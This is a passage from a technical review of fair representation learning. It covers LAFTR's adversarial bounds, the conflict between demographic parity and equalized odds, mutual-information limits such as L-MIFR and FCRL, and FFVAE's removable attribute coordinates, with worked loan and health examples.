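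L_C is the classification loss, L_Dec is the reconstruction loss, and L_Adv is high when the adversary predicts the group well. The encoder, classifier and decoder minimize L, and the adversary maximizes it. The weight α sets how much training favors accuracy on the known task, β sets how much it favors keeping general information, and γ sets how strongly it removes the attribute. An owner with no particular task in mind can set α to zero, and one who cares only about the known task can set β to zero.

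Training uses batches of 64 people. For each batch, the encoder, classifier and decoder take one step to lower L while the adversary stays fixed. Then the adversary takes one step to raise L while the other three stay fixed. The classifier stands in for the indifferent vendor from the first section, and the adversary for the vendor who wants to discriminate. After training, the owner keeps only the encoder.

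For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

L_Adv = 1 − (average error in group 0) − (average error in group 1),

where the error for one person is |h(z) − a|. An adversary that gives everyone the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Because the formula averages the errors within each group before adding them, a small group counts as much as a large one. Madras and colleagues call this the group-normalized ℓ1 loss.

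For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, and the score is 2 minus the sum of four average errors, one for each combination of group and outcome. For equal opportunity, the score includes only the errors among people with one outcome. The paper uses Y = 0 for that outcome, but the slides of the conference talk by Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) use Y = 1.

### Why not cross-entropy?

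Cross-entropy averages over everyone, so when one group is much larger, it mostly rewards correct predictions for that group. Madras and colleagues illustrate this with a one-bit representation and a population in which only 5% of people belong to group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The adversary with the lowest cross-entropy outputs the true share of group 1 at each value of Z, which is 0.03 for Z = 0 and 0.4 for Z = 1. Both are below one half, so rounding its output to a group puts everybody in group 0 and shows no difference between the groups. But a vendor who approves only people with Z = 1 approves 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 0.37. The best adversary under the group-normalized loss predicts group 1 when Z = 1 and group 0 otherwise. It is right for 97% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so its score is 0.97 + 0.40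 − 1 = 0.37, which equals the gap.

The example slightly understates how well cross-entropy works, because training uses the probabilities, not the yes-or-no guesses. The best cross-entropy here is 0.167, compared with 0.199 for an adversary that ignores Z, so the encoder still gains something by removing the attribute. In theory, it should remove the attribute completely. *FairITR* (2026), which presents a method for assigning treatments to patients, proves that decisions are independent of the attribute at the global optimum of its adversarial game. In practice, an improvement of 0.03 is a weak incentive to remove a gap of 0.37, unless the owner notices the imbalance and raises γ.

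Madras and colleagues say that the group-normalized loss can be hard to optimize with gradients, and they leave open whether another loss would work better.

### Why the adversary's score limits every classifier

The main theorem in the LAFTR paper is that, for any yes-or-no classifier g that uses only Z, ΔDP is at most the score of the best possible adversary. The proof treats the classifier's decision as a guess at group membership, as does the argument by McNamara and colleagues in the first section.

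Suppose g approves group 0 more often than group 1. Let the adversary guess the opposite of g, so that it answers "group 1" for everyone the classifier refuses and "group 0" for everyone it approves. It is right about the approved people in group 0 and the refused people in group 1, so its score is

(approval rate in group 0) + (1 − approval rate in group 1) − 1 = ΔDP.

If g favors group 1 instead, the adversary copies g and gets the same result. The best adversary scores at least as well as this one, so its score is at least ΔDP for every g.

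The loan classifier from the first section approved 55% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. Suppose it used a representation with three possible values.

| Value of Z | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Lender's decision | Best guess of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 40% | 16% | Approve | Group 0 |
| q | 15% | 20% | Approve | Group 1 |
| r | 45% | 64% | Refuse | Group 1 |

The adversary that predicts the opposite of the lender's decision is right for 55% of group 0 and 64% of group 1. Its score is 0.55 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.19, which is the lender's ΔDP. The best adversary also uses the fact that q is slightly more common in group 1. It is right for 40% of group 0 and 84% of group 1, so it scores 0.24. No classifier that uses this representation can have a larger ΔDP, and a lender that approved only people with value p would have a ΔDP of 0.24.

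This is why the adversary should see Z, not just the classifier's output. An adversary that saw only the decisions could never score above 0.19, and training against it would amount to adding ΔDP for this one classifier to the loss. That wouldn't limit unfairness in another lender's classifier that uses the same representation.

The proof for equalized odds works the same way within each outcome. In the loan example, 25% of the defaulters in group 0 got loans and 10% of those in group 1 did. An adversary that guesses group 0 for defaulters who got loans and group 1 for defaulters who didn't scores 0.25 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.15. Approval rates are equal among people who repay, so the adversary scores 0 for them and its total is 0.15, which equals ΔEO.

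However, the adversary conditions on the outcome Y used in training, so the equalized odds guarantee bounds ΔEO only for Y. A different outcome Y′ divides people differently, so the theorem doesn't limit the differences in error rates between groups when a vendor predicts Y′. The demographic parity bound still applies because it doesn't depend on the outcome.

### The bound needs an adversary that training may not find

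Both theorems are about the best possible adversary, but training produces only one network after a limited number of steps. If that network misses the pattern in value q, the estimated limit is 0.19 when the true limit is 0.24. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) points out that adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the distance between the groups, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound.

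Balunović and colleagues tested how much this matters by running adversarial training with 100 random seeds on artificial data where a perfect solution exists. Each record has two numbers. Group 0 forms two clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The outcome is positive when both numbers have the same sign. An encoder that flips both signs for group 1 makes the groups identical, and the first number then predicts the outcome almost perfectly. The results of adversarial training varied widely across seeds, and a predictor could usually recover the group more than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

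Edwards and Storkey's version of the bound has the same gap. It covers only classifiers from the family that the adversary searches, so it does not cover a vendor's larger network. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes removal by adversarial training as often incomplete.

### Income prediction on Adult

Madras and colleagues first tested LAFTR on the task it was trained for, predicting income on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and trained an ordinary classifier on its output, using new data and no fairness constraint, as a vendor indifferent to fairness would. They set α to 1 and β to 0, and varied γ from 0.1 to 4 to see how accuracy falls as the gap shrinks. They did this for each of the three adversary objectives, measuring all three gaps for each.

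At small gaps, the objective designed for a fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap was measured by that criterion. For example, the encoder trained for demographic parity did best on ΔDP. This supports the view that the owner's choice of objective matters. The pattern was uneven elsewhere on the curves, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Some of the smaller leads may also be due to chance, because the curves keep only the best points from each sweep and, on two of the three plots, all the accuracies lie within about 1.5 percentage points of each other.

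The plots also suggest that demographic parity reduces accuracy the most on this dataset. According to the slides, accuracy ranges from about 80% to 85% in the ΔDP plot, but only from 83.8% to 85% in the ΔEO plot. This fits the difference in base rates, since a larger share of men than women in the data have high incomes.

### Ten medical conditions that training never saw

The second experiment tests the owner's problem, where the vendor's task is unknown. Madras and colleagues used insurance and hospital data on more than 60,000 patients from Heritage Health and treated being over 70 as the sensitive attribute. The outcome in training was whether a patient had a nonzero Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years from a patient's other illnesses. The new tasks were to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of the ten most common groups of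 conditions.

Madras and colleagues set β to 1, because without a reconstruction reward the adversary would remove everything unrelated to the Charlson index. Setting α to 0 worked best, so no classifier took part in training the encoder. They used the equalized odds objective for the adversary and report similar results with the other objectives. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate classifier for each condition.

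They compared LAFTR with four alternatives. The first was a network trained directly on the original data for each condition. The second and third reused the internal layer of a network trained to predict the Charlson index, one with a fairness penalty and one without. The fourth used an adversary that saw only the classifier's output and the true outcome. The table gives the average of each method's ten ΔEO values, the number of conditions on which it was the fairest, and the accuracy of a probe that predicts age group from its representation.

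| | Average ΔEO | Fairest on | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.261 | 0 | – |
| Reused layer, no fairness penalty | 0.244 | 1 | 0.787 |
| Reused layer, fairness penalty | 0.232 | 1 | 0.784 |
| Adversary sees only the output | 0.249 | 1 | 0.786–0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 7 | 0.761 |

LAFTR was the fairest on seven of the ten conditions and close to the fairest on most of the others, with only a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Madras and colleagues report that it lowered ΔEO by about 20% on average compared with the original data, but averaging the ten relative reductions in their table gives about 41%, and the average ΔEO is 39% lower. The 20% figure may be an error or may refer to some other comparison.

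The fairness penalty barely improved fairness on new tasks, even though it targeted the same attribute. It constrained one classifier's predictions but left information about the attribute in the layer below, where the next classifier could use it. The adversary that saw only the output had the same weakness. These experiments clearly support letting the adversary see Z.

The gaps are still large. For one condition, coded METAB3 in the dataset, LAFTR's ΔEO was 0.439, compared with 0.510 from the original data. The equalized odds theorem covers only the Charlson index, so none of these improvements was guaranteed.

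### Reading the probe result

About 74% of the patients were in the larger age group, so always guessing that group would be about 74% accurate. The probe was 76.1% accurate on LAFTR's representation and about 78.5% accurate on the reused layers. LAFTR therefore removed roughly half of the probe's advantage over this baseline.

Accuracy is a poor measure here for the same reason that cross-entropy was a poor loss. The published accuracy of 76.1% could come from a probe that gets everyone in the larger group right and 8% of the smaller group, which would allow a vendor a ΔDP of 0.08. It could also come from a probe that gets everyone in the smaller group right and 68% of the larger one, which would allow a ΔDP of 0.68. Equalized odds also doesn't require removing the attribute from the representation. If older patients more often have a nonzero Charlson index, a representation can satisfy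 the criterion and still reveal something about age through the index.

Madras and colleagues also measured the MMD between the two age groups. Training with the output-only adversary and a reconstruction reward gave 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as low as LAFTR's 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the probe recovered the age group from the resulting representation as easily as from an ordinary network's. An MMD close to zero with a fixed kernel is weak evidence that a representation no longer contains an attribute. Scaling down all the vectors, for example, would shrink the MMD without removing any information.

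### What the owner still has to choose first

LAFTR lets the owner train a representation without fixing the vendor's task, and the Health experiment shows that this can work. The owner still has to choose the sensitive attribute, the fairness criterion and the strength γ before training. In the experiments, the encoder also takes the attribute as an input, though this is optional.

Because LAFTR fixes the sensitive attribute during training, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) trained two separate LAFTR models on law school data, one against an adversary for race and one against an adversary for gender.

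The fairness criterion can also affect how much useful information the representation keeps. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), on recommender systems, warns that an adversary that ignores the outcome may remove legitimate signals about people's tastes along with the bias. LAFTR's equalized odds objective conditions on the outcome, so the representation can keep whatever the outcome reveals about the group.

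### Steadier training

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to stop the encoder and adversary from destabilizing each other. The simplest way is to phase in the adversary's influence on the encoder. *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) increases the strength of its gradient reversal layer along an S-shaped curve, so the model learns to group the data well before the fairness objective takes full effect.

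*A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns Edwards and Storkey's rule of thumb about a competent adversary into an explicit constraint. Its algorithm, SPACO, requires the adversary's loss to stay below a limit, which Cao and colleagues set at 0.65. They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, predicting blond hair with gender as the sensitive attribute.

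| | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates | Equalized odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness method | 96.0% | 0.188 | 0.506 |
| Standard adversarial training | 91.3% | 0.080 | 0.273 |
| SPACO | 90.8% | 0.057 | 0.076 |

SPACO's accuracy and fairness also changed more smoothly during training than the standard method's, which sometimes jumped abruptly. The figures are averages over three runs, and for each method Cao and colleagues report the fairest checkpoint with at least 90% accuracy. With two equal groups, no adversary can meet the constraint of a loss below 0.65 once the attribute is completely gone, because the best it can do is always answer 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. SPACO protects the predictions of one classifier, so the results don't show that it would produce a representation safe to release.

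*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) treats the two-sided training as a physical system that can oscillate, and adds a feedback controller that provably damps the oscillation near an equilibrium. The experiments cover image generators, which train against an adversary in a similar way, but not fairness.

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) removes the adversary. The method computes each group's characteristic function, which is the average of e^(i⟨t,z⟩) over the group's vectors z, at randomly chosen points t. Two distributions are the same exactly when their characteristic functions are the same. The penalty is the squared difference between each group's function and that of a standard Gaussian, e^(−‖t‖²/2). VFAE's MMD penalty similarly uses random cosines, but it moves the groups toward each other instead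 of toward a fixed target. Training is more stable without an adversary. However, the paper designs each representation for a single task and argues that retraining for a new one takes little compute, so it gives up the one choice that LAFTR leaves open after training, which is the task.

### Testing the finished encoder

More stable adversarial training still doesn't guarantee fairness on data the encoder has not seen. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a test after training. In its method, FRG, the owner chooses the largest acceptable ΔDP, ε, and the acceptable chance δ of exceeding it. FRG sets aside 10% of the training data and trains an encoder on the rest. It then trains a new adversary against the finished encoder and measures that adversary's ΔDP on the 10%. A standard statistical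 test turns the measurement into an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the limit is above ε, FRG returns no encoder. It doesn't try again on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

Luo, Wang and colleagues trained FRG on 20 random samples of each of three datasets, with δ set to 0.1. FRG stayed within ε at least 90% of the time and rarely returned nothing. They tuned LAFTR, one of the methods they compared it with, to satisfy ε on validation data, but it often exceeded ε on test data, even for the task it had trained on. On Heritage Health with gender as the sensitive attribute, LAFTR exceeded ε more often when the task changed from predicting the Charlson index to predicting age.

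FRG's guarantee still assumes, like LAFTR's theorem, that the adversary is the best possible one. Luo, Wang and colleagues approximate this adversary with a network trained separately from the encoder. That is easier than training both at once, but a vendor with a better network could find a larger gap than the one measured in the test.

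## Can one encoder satisfy several fairness criteria?

With LAFTR, the owner has to choose a fairness criterion before training. When base rates differ between groups, a single encoder can't avoid this choice by satisfying every criterion, because demographic parity and equalized odds conflict. No training method can remove the conflict, so the owner can at best satisfy several criteria approximately.

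### Why parity and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, so both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). In a group with base rate p, the classifier approves a share TPR of the people who would repay and a share FPR of the people who would default. The group's approval rate is therefore

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

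Only p differs between the groups, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

ΔDP = (TPR − FPR) × |p₁ − p₀|.

For example, take a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.1, base rates of 0.2 and 0.5, and 100 applicants in each group.

| | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these | Approved in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 24 |
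| Group 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The gap in approval rates is the difference between TPR and FPR times the difference in base rates, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier approves good and bad applicants at the same rate. The gap grows as the classifier improves, reaching 0.3 for a perfect one.

If the lender wants parity instead and keeps its decisions for group 1, it has to approve 21 more people in group 0. Only four of the people it refused in that group would repay, so at least 17 of the new loans go to people who will default. The false positive rate in group 0 rises from 10% to at least 31%, while the rate in group 1 stays at 10%.

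Other criteria require people with the same prediction to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. In the table, 67% of the approved people in group 0 repay, compared with 89% in group 1. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when base rates differ, a classifier can't equalize both this share and the error rates, as long as some of the people it approves default. A year earlier, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores that are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, such scores can't have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome and also among people without it.

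### What independence secures and what it rules out

As the first section showed, a Z that is independent of A guarantees demographic parity for any task on the same population. A classifier on this Z has no gap in approval rates between groups, so by the formula above, if it also satisfies equalized odds and base rates differ, its TPR must equal its FPR. In that case, a vendor who has only Z can satisfy equalized odds only with a classifier that can't distinguish positives from negatives.

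Equal base rates don't guarantee equalized odds either. Suppose Z is a single bit that equals 1 for half of each group. In a later task, the outcome equals the bit in group 0 and its opposite in group 1, so both base rates are 50%. A vendor who approves everyone with a bit of 1 approves exactly the qualified people in group 0 and exactly the unqualified people in group 1, so ΔEO is 2, the maximum. Z alone gives no information about a person's group, but Z and the outcome together determine it.

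According to *Fair Representation*, by Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, people often wrongly assume that a representation without sensitive information makes predictions fair by every definition. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* concludes that equalized odds requires designing the encoder around a known task, as LAFTR does.

### When the applicants change

Even the parity guarantee depends on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer has a ΔDP close to 1 on some population. Such a classifier gives some people in one group a different answer from some people in the other, so a population made up of only those people, half from each group, has a gap of 1. Any encoder that doesn't map everyone to the same vector allows such a classifier,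 so no useful encoder can guarantee parity for every population.

Real populations change less drastically. Suppose half of each group in the owner's data has vector p and half has vector q, and a lender approves the people with p. At one branch, 70% of group 0 applicants have p, compared with 40% of group 1 applicants. The lender's ΔDP there is 0.30, although the encoder passed every test on the owner's data. In general, the gap can grow by at most the sum of the changes in the two groups' distributions, here 0.2 + 0.1. An owner who can estimate how much applicants differ between branches can therefore still give a weaker guarantee.

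Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other. This example doesn't support their claim. Demographic parity compares rates calculated within each group, so changing only the groups' sizes doesn't change the gap. The gap can change when different kinds of people apply within each group, as when two job openings attract different people.

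### Two tasks and one encoder

Lechner and colleagues also ask whether an encoder can guarantee equalized odds for two tasks on a fixed population. They prove that if base rates differ for at least one task, no encoder can do this while allowing perfect predictions for both.

If Z allows perfect predictions of both who will repay a loan and who will stay in a job for a year, a vendor could use the repayment classifier to predict who stays, or the reverse. Equalized odds for both tasks then requires four conditions. People who stay must be equally likely to repay in both groups, and so must people who leave. People who repay must be equally likely to stay in both groups, and so must people who default. If we sort each group into four cells by the two outcomes, each condition makes the ratio between two cells the same in both groups. Together, the conditions give both groups the same proportions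 in every cell, so the groups must have equal base rates for each task.

The theorem does not hold when the two tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, an exception the paper leaves out. In that case, a representation that records only who will repay allows perfect predictions and satisfies equalized odds for both tasks, whatever the base rates.

Some fairness criteria are impossible for an encoder to guarantee, even for one known task. For example, no encoder can guarantee that approvals are equally reliable in both groups, because a vendor can approve everybody whatever the representation. If the base rates of repayment are 20% and 50%, the approved people in each group then repay at those same rates.

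Lechner and colleagues agree that an encoder can achieve demographic parity on a stable population, so calling the search for generic fair representations "basically a futile effort" is too strong for that criterion. For equalized odds, their theorem about two tasks assumes perfect accuracy and exact fairness, and they leave open how much an encoder can guarantee when both are only approximate.

### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

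Shen and colleagues work on this approximate version, for tasks the owner doesn't know. They describe a representation with two numbers:

- α is the largest score an adversary can get at predicting the group from Z, on LAFTR's scale from 0 to 1.
- β is 1 minus the largest possible difference between the TPR and FPR of a classifier that predicts the outcome from Z. A small β means that Z predicts the outcome well.

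If α and β are both zero, every classifier on Z satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and the calibration criteria exactly, but both can be zero only if the base rates are equal. When the base rates differ, β can be zero only if α is at least as large as the difference, and reducing α below that point requires a larger β.

For other values, Shen and colleagues calculate the worst case over all classifiers and all representations with a given α and β. The gaps in error rates depend on only three facts about each vector: whether the classifier approves it, which group it is more common in, and which outcome it is more common with. This gives eight kinds of vector, so a representation can be described by 32 numbers, the share of each kind in each of the four combinations of group and outcome. The constraints and the gap are linear in these numbers, so a standard solver finds the exact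 worst case. For each criterion, the worst case is at most the larger of α and β times a constant that depends on the base rates and group sizes.

Shen and colleagues tested this on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained an encoder without income labels to reconstruct the records, using an MMD penalty to reduce differences between the groups. They then trained a seven-layer network on the finished representation to predict income.

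| | Reconstruction only, measured | With MMD penalty, measured | With MMD penalty, guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in positive rates | 0.177 | 0.029 | 0.146 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.096 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0.526 |
| Calibration gap | 0.178 | 0.102 | 0.292 |

All the measured gaps fell, and the calibration gap came close to 0.098, the minimum possible with the Adult dataset's base rates. But the proven upper bound on the gap in true positive rates is 1, which any classifier satisfies. Part of the reduction in the gaps came from weaker predictions, since the average of the accuracies for high and low incomes fell from 81% to 68%.

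The guarantees are much tighter when the outcome is easy to predict and unrelated to the attribute. Shen and colleagues also used images of objects on a robot arm, with the object's color as the sensitive attribute and the background color as the outcome. The predictor was 96% accurate. The gap in true positive rates was guaranteed to be at most 0.106, and the measured gap was 0.004.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because Shen and colleagues assume a fixed population and cover only tasks that Z predicts well. They argue that this is enough, since nobody is likely to use inaccurate predictions. However, the Adult classifier is accurate enough that a lender might well use a similar one, and it has no useful guarantee for true positive rates. Also, a vendor who wants to discriminate doesn't need accurate predictions.

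The owner can't calculate β until someone supplies labels for the task, so before release it can state only the parity guarantee. Even that guarantee depends on how good the adversary is, as LAFTR's bound does. Shen and colleagues estimated α with the same kind of seven-layer network.

### Fairness limits as limits on information

An owner can also decide how much unfairness to allow and make training respect that limit. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, express this with mutual information:

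maximize I(X; Z | A) subject to I(Z; A) < ε.

The encoder maximizes how much information Z gives about a person's record X to someone who already knows the person's group. Storing the group in Z therefore does not increase this quantity. The owner chooses ε, the most information that Z may contain about the group.

Neither quantity is easy to calculate, so Song and colleagues replace them with bounds. A decoder that receives Z and A provides a lower bound on the first, as in VFAE. For the second, they use two estimates. One is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a prior. It is always at least I(Z; A), but keeping it small also restricts the other information Z can hold. The other estimate comes from an adversary and is closer to the true value, but like LAFTR's bound, it requires the best possible adversary.

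Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus λ₁ times the KL estimate plus λ₂ times the adversary's estimate. Song and colleagues show that earlier methods approximately fit the same formula with fixed weights. VFAE sets λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to its MMD weight β. LAFTR sets λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to γ/β, the ratio of its adversary and reconstruction weights. Users of these methods have to try many weights to find one that meets a given limit, because a weight has no fixed relation to a level of unfairness. L-MIFR, Song and colleagues' method, adjusts the weights during training. It raises a weight while the encoder exceeds the corresponding limit, which pushes the encoder back below it.

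Song and colleagues compared one run of L-MIFR for each limit with a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights. L-MIFR's representations kept more information about the records, with about a twenty-fifth of the computation.

Song and colleagues also trained one encoder for parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity together, on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute. They limited the mutual information for each criterion to 0.1. The encoder met all three limits, with reported values of 0.08 for parity and 0.09 for equalized odds. With fixed weights, they had to double the weight for each criterion four times before the encoder met the limits, which took 12 times as much computing. So one encoder can meet several criteria when the limits are above zero, but for equalized odds and equal opportunity the result covers only income as the label.

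### How strict is a limit on information?

A limit on I(Z; A) is useful only if the owner knows what gap in decisions it allows. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that the information has to be at least some function of ΔDP, for any decision rule that uses only Z. The function increases with ΔDP, so lowering the information also lowers the largest possible gap. For two groups of equal size, the relation is

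I(Z; A) ≥ ½[(1 + ΔDP) ln(1 + ΔDP) + (1 − ΔDP) ln(1 − ΔDP)].

| Limit on I(Z; A), in natural logarithms | Largest possible ΔDP |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.00125 | 0.05 |

Halving the gap requires reducing the information to about a quarter. A limit of 0.1, like the one in the experiment with three criteria, would still allow a lender to approve 72% of one group and 28% of the other. The actual gaps may be much smaller, but the limit alone doesn't ensure that.

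Gupta and colleagues want a limit that doesn't depend on an adversary, so their method, FCRL, uses an identity. The encoder computes Z from X and random noise, so

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A).

The KL divergence from a prior gives an upper bound on I(Z; X). A contrastive test gives a lower bound on I(Z; X | A). In this test, a model has to match a record to its own vector among the vectors of other people from the same group. Knowing the group doesn't help, so the encoder does well only by storing other information. Together, the two bounds give an upper bound on I(Z; A) without a decoder or an adversary.

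FCRL also trains Z to predict the outcome, but rewards only the information Z adds once the group is known. Without this condition, rewarding accuracy would encourage the encoder to encode group membership whenever base rates differ between groups. In the experiments, the condition let Gupta and colleagues reduce ΔDP sharply with only a small loss of accuracy.

FCRL reached a wider range of combinations of accuracy and parity than Song and colleagues' fixed-weight method on both Adult and Heritage Health. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, FCRL scored 0.307 on Adult and 0.319 on Health, compared with 0.251 and 0.202 for the fixed-weight method. The advantage on Adult came mainly from settings that allow a larger parity gap, because the two methods were about equally accurate at small gaps.

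### What can change after training?

L-MIFR's limits are fixed before training, so changing one requires a new run. FCRL is more flexible. Gupta and colleagues changed the weight on I(Z; A) in small steps and continued training the finished encoder after each step. This worked as well as training from scratch and took much less computing. But the owner still has to do the training, and because it produces a new encoder, vendors would need new vectors and probably new classifiers.

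Further training can change how strongly FCRL enforces parity, but it can't switch FCRL to another criterion. Gupta and colleagues leave equalized odds and equal opportunity for future work. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) introduces FREM, a newer method for attributes such as age or income that doesn't divide people into bands. For age, FREM measures how far the distribution of Z at each age is from the distribution for everyone, and training reduces the average distance. This limits how much the average predictions of any later classifier in a broad class can vary with age. Kong and colleagues handle equal opportunity with an extension of the algorithm, so with FREM the owner must also choose the criterion before training.

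The owner could train one encoder for each criterion and let vendors choose, but a vendor who gets two versions of the same people's data can combine them. Lechner and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features. Each feature on its own satisfies equalized odds, but the two match for everyone in one group and differ for everyone in the other, so together they reveal the group exactly. The owner would have to make sure no vendor gets both versions, or test the versions jointly.

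The vendor can also change the criterion by adjusting the classifier. Hardt and colleagues showed how to modify a trained classifier's decisions to equalize error rates, using each person's group and a set of true outcomes. If Z is independent of the group, the vendor needs each person's group as a separate input, which it could use to discriminate as easily as to correct an unfair classifier. So this option suits only vendors whom the owner trusts or a regulator can audit.

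## How does a flexibly fair autoencoder let attributes be removed later?

Creager and colleagues' FFVAE (Flexibly Fair Variational Autoencoder) collects the information about each sensitive attribute in its own coordinate of the vector and trains the rest of the vector to be independent of it. The owner can then remove an attribute after training by deleting its coordinate. LFR, VFAE and LAFTR are instead trained to keep the sensitive attribute out of the entire vector, so the owner has to name the attribute before training.

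Before training, the owner still has to list every attribute that someone might want to remove, and needs labels for all of them. Which of the listed attributes to remove for a particular vendor can be decided after training.

### One coordinate for each attribute

An FFVAE representation has two parts. The vector z holds general information about a person, and the vector b has one coordinate b_j for each sensitive attribute a_j. The encoder reads the record x, which doesn't include the sensitive attributes. It encodes z as any variational autoencoder would, but it outputs each b_j as a single number with no randomness. Creager and colleagues also tried random versions of b, but these improved neither training nor results.

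The decoder has two parts as well. A network rebuilds x from z and b together, while the prediction of a_j uses only b_j:

p(a_j = 1 | b_j) = σ(b_j) = 1/(1 + e^(−b_j)).

A b_j of 3 means a 95% chance that the person has the attribute, and a b_j of −3 means a 5% chance. This formula has no trainable weights, so training rewards the encoder only for putting information about race in the coordinate reserved for race.

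Creager and colleagues want each b_j to be highly informative about its a_j, z to be independent of every b_j, and the coordinates of b to be independent of one another. The coordinates of z may depend on each other, since nobody needs to delete them one at a time.

### The four terms of the objective

Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z, b)] + α·E[log p(a|b)] − γ·KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z)·Π_j q(b_j)) − KL(q(z, b|x) ‖ p(z, b)).

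The reconstruction term, log p(x|z, b), works as in any variational autoencoder. The predictiveness term, log p(a|b), is weighted by α and is high when every b_j predicts its attribute. The disentanglement term, weighted by γ, penalizes dependence between z and the coordinates of b. The last term is the usual penalty for deviating from the prior, which is a standard Gaussian for z and uniform for b. Because the uniform prior gives every value of b the same density, this penalty in effect acts only on z.

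Suppose an owner trains FFVAE on the divided town from the first section, with group as the sensitive attribute. If α is zero, the code may have independent parts, but training doesn't make the coordinate b₁ predict the group. Creager and colleagues point out that FFVAE is then equivalent to FactorVAE, an earlier method for learning independent coordinates without labels. If γ is zero, b₁ predicts the group, but z may still record who lives east of the river. Deleting b₁ would then achieve no more than deleting the group column from the original data.

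### Total correlation and shuffled batches

The disentanglement term is a total correlation, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of several variables and the product of their marginal distributions. It is zero only if the variables are jointly independent. In FFVAE, the variables are z as a whole and each coordinate of b.

Independence between pairs is not enough, as the matching bit in the first section showed. Suppose b₁ and b₂ record two unrelated attributes, each of which divides the population in half, and z is the matching bit. If the owner deletes b₁, a vendor can still work out the first attribute for everyone from z and b₂. The total correlation detects this dependence. Four combinations occur, each with probability 1/4, but the product of the separate distributions gives each of them 1/8, so the total correlation is ln 2, or about 0.69.

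Calculating directly how much the pieces of a code depend on each other would require the distribution of codes over the whole population. Creager and colleagues estimate it from batches, using a method developed for FactorVAE. They split each person's code into z, b₁, b₂ and so on, then shuffle each piece separately among the people in the batch. This preserves the distribution of each piece but removes any relation between the pieces. They then train a discriminator, a network that classifies each vector as real or shuffled.

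Suppose that z records the neighborhood in the town and b₁ the group, and that again everyone in group 0 lives in the east and everyone in group 1 in the west. Half of the real vectors are (east, 0) and half are (west, 1), while all four combinations are equally common among the shuffled vectors. A good discriminator gives (west, 0) no chance of being real, because that vector occurs only among the shuffled ones. It gives (east, 0) a 2/3 chance, because that vector is twice as common among the real ones as among the shuffled ones.

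In general, if d is the best discriminator's probability that a vector is real, then d/(1 − d) is the ratio of the joint distribution to the product. The average logarithm of this ratio over the real vectors estimates the total correlation. In this example, the estimate is again ln 2. The encoder learns to lower this estimate while the discriminator keeps training, and on simple images, alternating single steps of the two kept training stable.

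Unlike LAFTR's adversary, FFVAE's discriminator doesn't need attribute labels, and a single one covers every attribute on the list. Like that adversary, it can miss a pattern, which makes the code look more independent than it is. The appendix of the FFVAE paper misprints the discriminator's loss, which should be ordinary cross-entropy with different labels for real and shuffled vectors.

### Removing an attribute

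After training, removal takes three steps:

1. Encode the record x to get z and b.
2. For each attribute to remove, delete its coordinate b_j or replace it with random noise unrelated to the person.
3. Train the downstream classifier on what remains, and treat every new record in the same way.

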